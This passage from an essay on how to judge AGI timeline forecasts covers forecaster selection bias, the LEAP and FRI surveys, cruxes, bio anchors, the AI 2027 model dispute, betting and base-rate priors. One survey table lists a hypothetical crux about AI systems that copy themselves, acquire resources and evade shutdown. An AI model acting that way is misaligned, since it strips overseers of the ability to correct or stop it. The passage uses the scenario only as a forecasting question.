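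AI Impacts compared predictions from different groups, using a collection of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median prediction from AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI researchers' predictions were several decades earlier than other people's, and futurists' were slightly earlier than AGI researchers'. These last two comparisons were less clear because the samples were small and ambiguous. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others.

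To get from these gaps to a bias, AI Impacts reasoned that several things could make the specialists' dates earlier, including selection, wishful thinking and self-interest, and few obvious things would make them later. The selection bias was therefore probably no larger than the gap. AI Impacts also placed most of the bias in the smaller group. If the whole population is right on average, and a share *p* of it joins the specialists, then

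specialists' bias = (1 − *p*) × gap

If the two groups' forecasts are 20 years apart and specialists make up 10% of people, the specialists' forecasts are 18 years too early and everyone else's are 2 years too late.

The gap is an unreliable upper bound on the bias, however, because expertise could push dates either way, as AI Impacts acknowledged. If specialists know of obstacles that add ten years, and their optimism subtracts thirty, the observed gap is 20 years but the bias is 30. If the specialists simply know more, the bias could be zero. The futurists' early dates are slight evidence of selection, because enthusiasm explains them better than technical expertise does, but there were only six futurists. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2015 analysis by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

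The two-decade figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes a time when AGI was a small speciality, and some of the largest AI companies now pursue it openly. In a part of the analysis that has aged better, AI Impacts pointed out that selecting optimists into a group does no harm by itself, but becomes a problem when one group makes most of the predictions. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers. An average of published forecasts will lean towards the group that publishes most, whatever causes the groups to disagree.

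### LEAP's groups in 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, experts gave a slightly later median date for AGI than superforecasters did. If enthusiasm for AI made specialists' forecasts decades too early, the superforecasters, who are generalists, should have given much later dates. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the two groups gave the same probability.

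How much this comparison can show depends on who was in each group. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others. They invited 67 superforecasters from a list kept by Good Judgment Inc., and 60 took part. These forecasters didn't get onto the list by being enthusiastic about AI, which makes them a useful comparison group, although 60 people from one company's list are also a small community.

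Experts were much harder to recruit. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list took part, about 3%, compared with 96 of 881 on the policy list, or 11%. Two other differences between invitees and participants bear directly on selection:

| Characteristic | Invited experts | Participants | Participants after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |

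Murphy and colleagues defined ties to effective altruism broadly enough to include anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had ever received the movement's funding, so the percentages are upper limits. Their aggregate results barely changed when they gave less weight to over-represented groups and more to under-represented ones.

This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting would change the average little even if the groups disagreed widely. Cutting the effective altruists' share from 28% to 12% moves an average by 16% of the difference between them and everyone else, so if they expected AGI ten years earlier, the average would move by only 1.6 years. Reweighting also can't correct the average if the laboratory staff who answered had milder views than those who didn't, since it only counts the same mild answers more heavily.

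Murphy and colleagues also compared the four kinds of expert and found small differences, few of them statistically significant. Those comparisons come from the panel's first three surveys, which covered topics such as electricity use, work and drug discovery, but not the year AGI will arrive. Only 20 of the 76 industry participants worked for the five leading companies the paper singled out. These results therefore can't show whether staff at those companies, or the laboratory leaders who predict human-level AI by 2026 to 2029, are biased.

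The wording of the AGI question may also have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A superforecaster who privately expects AGI in 2065, but thinks the experts will declare it in 2050, should answer 2050. But a commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* noted that researchers often ask what other people will say because it reduces the temptation to give a socially acceptable answer.

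Superforecasters and experts had been much further apart in 2022 on a question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of this by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so a reader at the time could have attributed the gap to community membership. By 2026, with different people and a different definition, the gap had disappeared. The experts may have known something in 2022 that later became plain to everyone, or superforecasters may have started deferring to experts. The comparison is weak in any case, because at most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question.

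### Independence from the AI companies

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their examples show that having a separate employer is not enough. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard but released a substantially different version. A forecaster with no ties to either company who extrapolated from those scores could still have produced a forecast biased by the companies' incentives.

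Much of what outsiders know about AI speeding up AI research also comes from researchers at AI companies, who have reasons to emphasise the speed-up, as Sarma and colleagues note. The companies keep the best evidence, such as internal productivity measurements, to themselves. Honest reports can also mislead. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but the trial shows why using AI daily doesn't guarantee knowing how fast it is progressing.

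Prediction markets pay for accuracy, which should help. But someone with a large stake in AI companies might gain more by moving the market's forecast date than they would lose on the bet, particularly if few people trade on the question.

The RAND review needs the same scrutiny. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. All three companies have an interest in what people believe about AGI. Their models may not have slanted the review, but readers should check the original source of any claim they rely on. The acknowledgements thank Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the people forum users deferred to most in 2022. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly and who co-wrote the LEAP paper. Experts on this subject are so few that a review of the field's independence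 has to draw on people it discusses.

LEAP is also tied to this community through its funding. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her biological anchors report, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. There is little sign that the grant pushed the panel toward early dates, since most of its forecasts are for much slower progress than the laboratory leaders claim.

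### When arguments are selected

Selection can affect arguments as well as people. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster sceptical of high estimates of existential risk, pointed out that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. Suppose there are twenty good arguments on each side, and people have so far found fifteen for early dates and five for late ones. A newcomer who weighs all the known arguments fairly will lean early, even if nobody has been dishonest or copied anyone else.

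A critic replied that academics win recognition for showing what current systems can't do, and that the hours researchers spend matter more than whether they form a community. This is a fair correction, though a paper showing that a model fails at some task today bears only indirectly on when AGI will arrive.

Other filters affect which arguments and forecasts people hear. Some people keep arguments for early dates private because they fear spreading dangerous ideas. Alarming forecasts may also spread because they are alarming, which can skew what a community reads even when the forecasts come from outsiders. Readers can correct for these filters by looking hardest on the side where fewer people have looked and asking what a larger effort there would probably have found.

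### From bias to discount

A speaker's motive affects how strongly a statement counts as evidence, but it doesn't show that the statement is false. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2032 a 20% chance, and the head of an AI company announces that it will arrive by then. The listener thinks the executive would say so with probability 90% if it were true and 80% if it were false. The announcement therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 0.9/0.8, raising the probability from 20% to 22%. The same statement from a disinterested expert, who would make it with probability 60% if it were true and 20% if it were false, would have raised the probability to 43%.

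So a listener should stay close to their earlier belief when the speaker has a stake in the forecast. Moving to a later date because the executive predicted an early one would be a mistake, unless executives were more likely to make that prediction when it was false. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more attention. If the same executive said that AGI would not arrive by 2032, the listener's probability should fall from 20% to 11%. Similarly, a well-known sceptic who concedes that AGI is near provides stronger evidence than one who repeats that it is far away.

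Discounting a whole group is harder, because the people who join it may know more than those who don't. Some people join AI laboratories because they noticed early that the technology was working. Suppose laboratory staff have a median forecast of 2032 and well-informed outsiders have a median of 2048. If a quarter of the 16-year gap reflects the staff's better knowledge, a reader should settle on about 2044, and if three-quarters does, on about 2036. The outsiders may also be biased. If fear of sounding strange has made their median four years too late, the two answers become 2041 and 2035. The size of the discount depends mostly on how much of the gap comes from knowledge, and a reader can't work that out from a list of the staff's motives.

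### Separating bias from information

Forecasts from before people joined would help most. Imagine that researchers recorded the dates of job applicants, followed both those who joined a laboratory and similar people who went elsewhere, and asked again two years later:

| Group | Median at application | Median two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the laboratory | 2034 | 2029 |
| Took other jobs | 2044 | 2041 |

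The groups' forecasts differed by ten years before anyone started work, so office culture and shares in the company can't explain that part of the gap. Those who went elsewhere shortened their forecasts by three years, presumably because of public news. Those who joined shortened theirs by five, and the extra two years may come from conformity, incentives or inside information. An interviewer could also ask applicants for their reasons, to see whether the initial ten-year gap came from evidence or temperament.

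Another test is whether people's forecasts change after they leave. Pressure and pay are less likely to explain a 2029 forecast if former employees still give it after selling their shares and finding new colleagues, and more likely if their forecasts move back towards 2041. However, leavers also lose access to inside information, which could change their forecasts too. They are also a selected group, since people who disagree with their colleagues have more reason to leave. The best people to follow are therefore those who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, for laboratories or any other community, as are measurements of how owning shares affects a person's forecasts.

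Accuracy on shared questions is easier to check, because LEAP and similar projects ask different groups about the same near-term events. Suppose laboratory staff expect a set of milestones in 18 months on average and outsiders expect them in 36, but they arrive in 24. The staff's forecast was six months too early, and the outsiders' was twelve months too late. A reader who had adjusted the staff's forecast all the way to the outsiders' would have been less accurate than one who had believed the staff. Near-term milestones are an imperfect guide to AGI, but they can show whether a group's forecasts have been too early, and by how much.

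## Bringing out the assumptions a forecaster has not stated

A forecaster's sources and circumstances don't fully explain her forecast, which also depends on what she assumed before she looked at any evidence. An interviewer can recover some of these assumptions, sometimes with one extra question and a little arithmetic. Other methods take longer. Getting a set of conditional forecasts takes an hour or two, reading a model can take days, and a bet may tie up money for years.

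### Solving for the prior

The arithmetic needs two numbers from the forecaster. One is her probability that AGI will arrive by a certain year. The other is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by that year than if it doesn't. Dividing the one by the other, in odds form, gives the prior:

prior odds = current odds / likelihood ratio

Suppose Nadia gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and Felix gives it 10%. Both say the progress of the past five years favours arrival by 2035 by 4 to 1. Nadia's odds are now 1:1, so her prior odds were 1:4, or 20%. Felix's are now 1:9, so his prior odds were 1:36, or about 2.7%. They agree about the evidence and differ only in their priors. More benchmark charts of the same kind would therefore change Felix's mind slowly, and the two would do better to discuss which past technologies each considers comparable. If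 Felix had instead said the evidence counted against early arrival by 9 to 4, his prior would also have been 20%, and they would do better to discuss the charts.

A theorem by Robert Aumann helps explain why such a gap can survive a long conversation. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people must end up with the same probability if they have identical priors, all know one another's final probabilities and all know that everyone is rational. If Nadia and Felix still disagree after a frank discussion, at least one of those conditions has failed. The paper singles out identical priors as a problematic assumption.

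Dividing a forecaster's odds by the weight she gave the evidence misleads when she had already used that evidence to form her prior. Suppose Nadia settled on 20% after studying how fast computing power was growing, then multiplied her odds by four, to reach 50%, because computing power was growing so fast. Dividing by four returns 20%, which already reflects the trend. To find what she believed before she knew about the trend, the interviewer has to divide by four again, which gives odds of 1:16, or about 6%. Nadia counted the trend twice, so by her own reckoning her forecast should be 20%, not 50%. The interviewer can't tell this from the two numbers she gave, and has to ask what she already knew when she chose her starting point. A forecast she wrote down at the time is better evidence of this than her memory.

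Overlapping evidence causes a similar error. If Nadia says that AI companies' revenue and benchmark scores each favour early arrival by 4 to 1, dividing her current odds by both ratios gives a prior of 6%. But if the two overlap and together favour it by only 5 to 1, her prior was about 17%.

The likelihood ratio can also depend on an unstated assumption, because "not by 2035" covers everything from 2036 to never. Someone who otherwise expects AGI around 2040 will find today's progress nearly as likely either way, while someone who otherwise expects it around 2150 will see that progress as much stronger evidence for AGI by 2035. Two people can agree on every fact about current systems and still report different ratios, so it helps to ask when each expects AGI if it does not arrive by 2035.

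Some forecasters can't give a single probability from which to work out their prior. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability hides. Its example is a die with a star on one side and several sides nobody has seen. If asked how confident to be that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one star, but if asked whether a star *could* come up, you might say 4/6, because four sides could have one. A timeline forecaster can give a similar pair of figures. If hers are 10% and 60%, and she accepts the ratio of 4 to 1, her implied prior is anywhere between 2.7% and 27%. Treating a figure in the middle as her prior would be false precision.

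### Conditional forecasts and cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. To find one, an interviewer asks the forecaster how likely some event is, then asks for the main forecast twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

For example, suppose Grace gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance. She thinks it 40% likely that by the end of 2028 an AI system will reliably complete month-long software projects without help. If one does, she will raise her AGI forecast to 80%, and if none does, she will lower it to 30%. Her colleague Hugo gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance. He also thinks the software milestone 40% likely, but he would only go up to 13% if it is reached and down to 8% if it isn't. They agree on how likely the milestone is but disagree about how much it should change the AGI forecast. Hugo may be assuming that software is unusually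 easy to automate, which neither of them had stated.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures how good a crux is by the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The score compares *H* now with its expected value once the answer is known. Grace's milestone scores 18% and Hugo's about 1%. A perfect question, equivalent to learning the outcome itself, would score 100%. The measure multiplies the size of a change of mind by its likelihood, so an event that would astonish everyone gets a low score if nobody expects it to happen.

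### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the institute used this method with people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The study was about risk, but several of its questions were about dates, and it is the most thorough published attempt to find the assumptions behind this kind of disagreement.

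*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met one-to-one on video calls, where a moderator usually asked each of them to summarise the other's view.

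The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the continued disagreement either, because each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

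The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table shows the median answers to five of these questions. The unconditional medians for catastrophe were about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptical: chance of event | Sceptical: risk if it happens |
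|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

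Whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities was among the best questions for bringing the sides together. Sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten if evaluators found them, and concerned participants would become slightly less worried if years passed without such a finding. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Economic growth, which often comes up in debates about AI, had no value as a crux for the median person on either side.

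Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Concerned participants would learn most from a change of mind among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and sceptics from one among superforecasters. A change of mind among alignment researchers would not move the median sceptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected their peers to have good new information, rather than just planning to follow them. Either way, much of what participants believed depended on whom they trusted, and an interviewer who asked only about AI would have missed this.

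The groups also began with different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, so extinction within decades would require many unlikely things to go wrong. Concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out. These assumptions are effectively priors, and both groups still held them after eight weeks of arguing about AI.

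Both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they were centuries apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, which the median concerned participant thought 43% likely and the median sceptic 2%. Most sceptics therefore expected AI to become very capable but doubted that it would soon take over. A reader could not have learned this from their low forecasts of catastrophe alone.

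The 405-year gap may be partly due to the wording. In a comment on the summary *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether AI "displaces" humans if people willingly follow AI advisers who represent their interests, or if humans gradually turn themselves into AIs. Participants who answered such questions differently would give different years even if they expected the same events.

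There are other reasons not to read too much into the small movements. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The researchers asked them about one event at a time, so nobody knows how far a participant would move if several surprising things happened together. A very low forecast also limits how much movement the forecaster can expect. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Academics who work with their opponents don't change their minds easily either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done so, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

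### Conditional trees

The participants in that project had to find their cruxes while arguing. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better cruxes by interviewing people separately. They asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk how likely AI was to reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Then they asked each interviewee for an event that would change this estimate a lot and that the interviewee thought at least 10% likely. They next asked what would matter most if that event had happened, and repeated the question until the answers formed a branching tree.

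The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of them alongside the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3% of the raters' uncertainty on average, while the best popular question would remove 0.28%. The popular questions were mostly about faster AI progress or AI's social and economic effects, while interviewees more often raised concrete harms and whether researchers could align AI.

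With only eight raters, the multiple could easily differ in another sample, but it seems safe to conclude that the questions that attract the most forecasters aren't chosen for what they reveal. The method is laborious, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that turn only one or two indicators into proper forecasting questions, which is about right for a reader who wants to understand one person's AGI date. Anyone can try the method on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that pairs the extinction question with four of the best indicators.

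### Reading the model: biological anchors

Some forecasters publish a model, and a reader with a free weekend can look for the assumptions in it. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 is a good one to learn from because its inputs have since met several years of data. In outline, it worked like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Nobody could observe this, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and gave each a weight.
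2. Project how fast computation would get cheaper and how much more companies would spend on it.
3. Project how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.
4. For each future year, add up the weight on the guesses that companies could by then afford. The total is the probability that a transformative model is feasible by that year.

The median was in the early 2050s. Cotra could extrapolate hardware prices and spending from past records, but she weighted the anchors by her own judgement. Those weights mattered a great deal because the anchors' estimates of the computation required differed enormously. If the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 4.7-fold a year, a requirement a trillion times what was available in 2020 would take about 18 years to reach. Each further factor of a thousand adds four and a half years, so a reader who prefers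 a larger anchor will get a later date from the same trends.

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the report's performance in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from ever larger amounts of computation, and with coming close on prices and spending. He says Cotra's worst error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's figure implied that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Alexander puts the actual improvement at 200% a year, using Epoch estimates that the analyst John Crox compiled in a report card on a later version of the model. In the example above, replacing 30% with 200% cuts the wait from 18 years to under 12.

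Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system yet performs. An improvement of 30% a year means halving about every 32 months, so this adjustment doubled the halving time. An improvement of 200% a year means halving in under eight months. Her adjustment therefore accounts for roughly a third of the error, and the study accounts for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching a 2012 classifier had become easy.

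In 2020, Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment for it. Her warning showed which assumption to question, but people who quoted only her forecast date missed it.

The model also left out the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that included it, and his median was 2043 instead of 2053. Leaving out a process assumes that its effect is zero, and this assumption is harder to spot than one stated as a number.

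Alexander goes further and writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, since the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That range fits the discussion around him better than the field as a whole. He belonged to the *AI 2027* team, and the median LEAP expert still predicted 2050 in the spring of 2026, though using a demanding definition of AGI. The data can show that Cotra underestimated one input, but until AGI arrives they can't show that her date was twenty years too late. Her anchors remain untested, and if the true requirement is larger than she thought, that error will partly offset the first.

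### When the curve decides the date

Sometimes the assumption is in the choice of equation rather than in a number. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. The model allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

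Suppose AI can handle one-hour tasks today, the next doubling in task length takes six months, and AGI requires handling tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a working year. AGI is then 11 doublings away.

| Growth | 2,000-hour tasks | Tasks 1,000 times longer still | Any length at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes six months | 5.5 years | 10.5 years | No limit |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 3.4 years | 4.5 years | Under 5 years |

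If the doubling times shrink in this way, they add up to no more than five years, however many doublings there are. A forecaster who picks this curve has in effect assumed that AGI will arrive within five years, and arguments about how hard AGI is will barely change the date. A sceptic could multiply the difficulty by a million and still get a date within those five years.

In June 2025 titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long article that found many problems with the model. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, much of the criticism concerned the lack of justification for the superexponential curve. Its author had earlier experimented with the simulation, found the curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but had missed several other flaws that titotal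 identified. The critique mentions that the whole model was only about 300 lines of code, which is short enough for others to have read.

The AI 2027 team answered titotal's questions, and Eli Lifland checked the article for errors before publication. Lifland had released an updated model on 8 June, which titotal thought addressed some of the objections but not most of them. The team replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" available, and that they weren't sure which alternative titotal considered better. They argued that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and gave others something to criticise and build on. titotal held that a model needs either a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it.

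*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model's curves should match past data, and concludes that titotal was sometimes too strict. This has some merit, because a model that fits the past perfectly can still miss a coming acceleration. But the AI 2027 team's reply is a better argument for publishing the model than for believing its dates. If the case for acceleration rests on judgement, a reader should weigh it as judgement, and several thousand simulations that all use the same curve do not strengthen it. Another forecaster, using METR's time-horizon data, got a median of 2030 and gave 2027 less than a 10% chance.

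The quickest test of a timeline model is to change one input at a time to the value a well-informed opponent would choose, then replace the model's curve with a plain exponential, and see which change moves the date most. The forecaster should have to defend the assumption that this change replaced.

### Offering a bet

A bet makes it costly to exaggerate. If Leo says that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, he should be willing to risk £100 to win £100. If he would risk £100 only to win £300 or more, his break-even probability is 100/400, or 25%, and his stated 50% seems to exaggerate what he believes.

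A well-known objection is that money may be worth little after AGI arrives. Leo may expect to be dead, or so rich that another £100 makes no difference. Suppose he values a pound after AGI at a fifth of a pound without it. He then needs £500 in winnings to justify a £100 stake, even though he sincerely believes his 50% forecast. Someone who ignored this would infer a probability of 100/600, or 17%. The odds inferred from Leo's bets will equal his real odds multiplied by the relative value he places on a pound after AGI, which is one fifth in this example.

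One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose she gives Leo £1,000 in the autumn of 2026, and he promises to pay her £2,500 at the end of 2035 if AGI hasn't arrived. Leo can spend the money while it is still useful to him. If he ignores interest, he should accept if his probability of AGI by then is above 60%. But at 5% interest a year, £1,000 grows to about £1,550 in nine years, and the threshold falls to 38%. The sceptic also has to trust Leo to have £2,500 set aside if AGI doesn't arrive, even though he expects the world to change beyond recognition.

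Betting on a crux avoids most of these problems. Grace and Hugo could bet on the software milestone for 2028, when both will probably still care about money. But they agree on its probability, so they would have nothing to bet on and would learn that they disagree about a later step. A clear bet can also be a poor crux. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a public bet on whether, by 2029, a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. By the ratings of McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters, learning the answer would remove only 0.27% of their uncertainty about whether AI will cause extinction.

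Refusing a bet is weak evidence that a forecaster is insincere. She may dislike gambling or expect a dispute about whether AGI has arrived. If she works for an AI company and her savings are in its shares, she already has a lot of money riding on AI and may not want to risk more. Accepting a bet is stronger evidence of sincerity, provided that the stake is large enough that losing it would hurt.

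### A short interview script

These questions take about half an hour and work for early and late forecasters alike:

1. What probability do you give AGI by 2035, and what would you have said if you had seen none of the progress since 2020?
2. Which evidence accounts for the difference, and did any of it also influence your starting point?
3. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2035, when do you expect it?
4. What could happen by the end of 2028, with at least a 10% chance, that would change your forecast most? What would your forecast be if it happened, and if it didn't?
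5. Which number or curve in your reasoning moves your date most, and what date do you get if you replace it with your critics' choice?
6. At what odds would you bet on the event you named for 2028?

Some answers will be rationalisations that the forecaster invents on the spot to defend a date she already held. The easiest sign to check is conditional forecasts that don't fit together. Suppose Marta gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, but says she would go to 70% if a milestone arrives by 2028 and to 65% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast should then be between 65% and 70%, however likely she thinks the milestone is. Another warning sign is treating every outcome as evidence for the same view, such as taking a new model to show that AGI is close and a delay to show that companies are hiding something even better. Sceptics do this when they take each new success to show only that the test was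 too easy.

Another sign of an unstated assumption is a stated reason that doesn't affect the forecast. If Marta puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% and gives growth in computing power as her main reason, her forecast should fall when the interviewer asks her to imagine that growth stopping in 2028. If it stays at 60%, something else supports it. A crux is no more informative if it is so unlikely that the forecaster never expects to face it, as when a sceptic says that only an AI that had overthrown a government would change his mind.

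People also contradict themselves because they are tired or have never thought about conditional probabilities. It is fairer to show Marta the inconsistency and ask which number she would change. If she lowers the 65% to 50% and can explain what she would infer from the missing milestone, the interviewer has uncovered a real assumption. If she can't explain the change and is only looking for numbers that preserve the 60%, then she settled on the 60% before the other numbers.

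## Comparing the forecast with base rates

A reader can check whether a forecaster's stated prior is reasonable by setting aside what she says about AI and looking at how often comparable things have happened. That frequency is a base rate, and the cases behind it are the reference class. Suppose a professor promises to finish the second edition of a textbook within a year. If 10 of her publisher's last 40 textbooks took a year or less, a sensible first estimate is 25%, however persuasive her plan is. But if authors finished 6 of the last 8 second editions within a year, the estimate is 75%. Her book belongs to both classes, and the reader can't calculate which one to use.

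Choosing a reference class is harder for AGI because there are no earlier arrivals to count. AGI fits only loosely into any class, whether ambitious technologies, published predictions about AI or measured trends, and the estimates from these classes vary widely.

### A prior from seventy years of trying

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what probability someone should give to AGI by 2036 if they have been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and have heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

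Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After the 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because it gives the first year a 50% chance. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. That figure would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

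He therefore replaces the rule's fixed settings with choices:

- The start date is when serious attempts began, usually 1956.
- The trial is a unit of effort, such as a calendar year, a given increase in research or a given increase in computation.
- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and so expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

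1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

and the chance that none of the next *k* trials succeeds is

(1/*f* + *n* − 1) / (1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1)

(A further setting controls how fast failures lower the estimate. These formulas use Davidson's preferred value, and halving it makes little difference.)

With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI in a single year falls from 1/300 in 1956 to 1/364 after 64 years without it. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

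Assuming AGI doesn't exist yet, there have been 70 failures by 2026, and ten years remain. The chance of no success is now 369/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 has fallen to 2.6%. Almost all of the fall comes from having fewer years left, since the probability for a full 16 years starting in 2026 is still 4.2%.

A long run of failure is thus weaker evidence than it sounds. Laplace's rule starts from an absurdly optimistic assumption, yet after seventy failures it gives AGI a 12% chance by 2036. A sceptic who says 1% must be relying on an *f* of about 1/1000 as well as the failures, which amounts to thinking in 1956 that AGI would probably take around a thousand years.

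### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose *f*. The table's last two columns give the formulas' results for each value, with a 1956 start and each calendar year counted as one trial.

| Reference class | What it suggests | *f* | AGI by 2036, from 2020 | AGI by 2036, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies a serious scientific field is trying to build | Optimistic: 50% within 50 years | 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
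| Same class | Cautious: 25% within 100 years | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Same class | Lower bound: 3% within 100 years | 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
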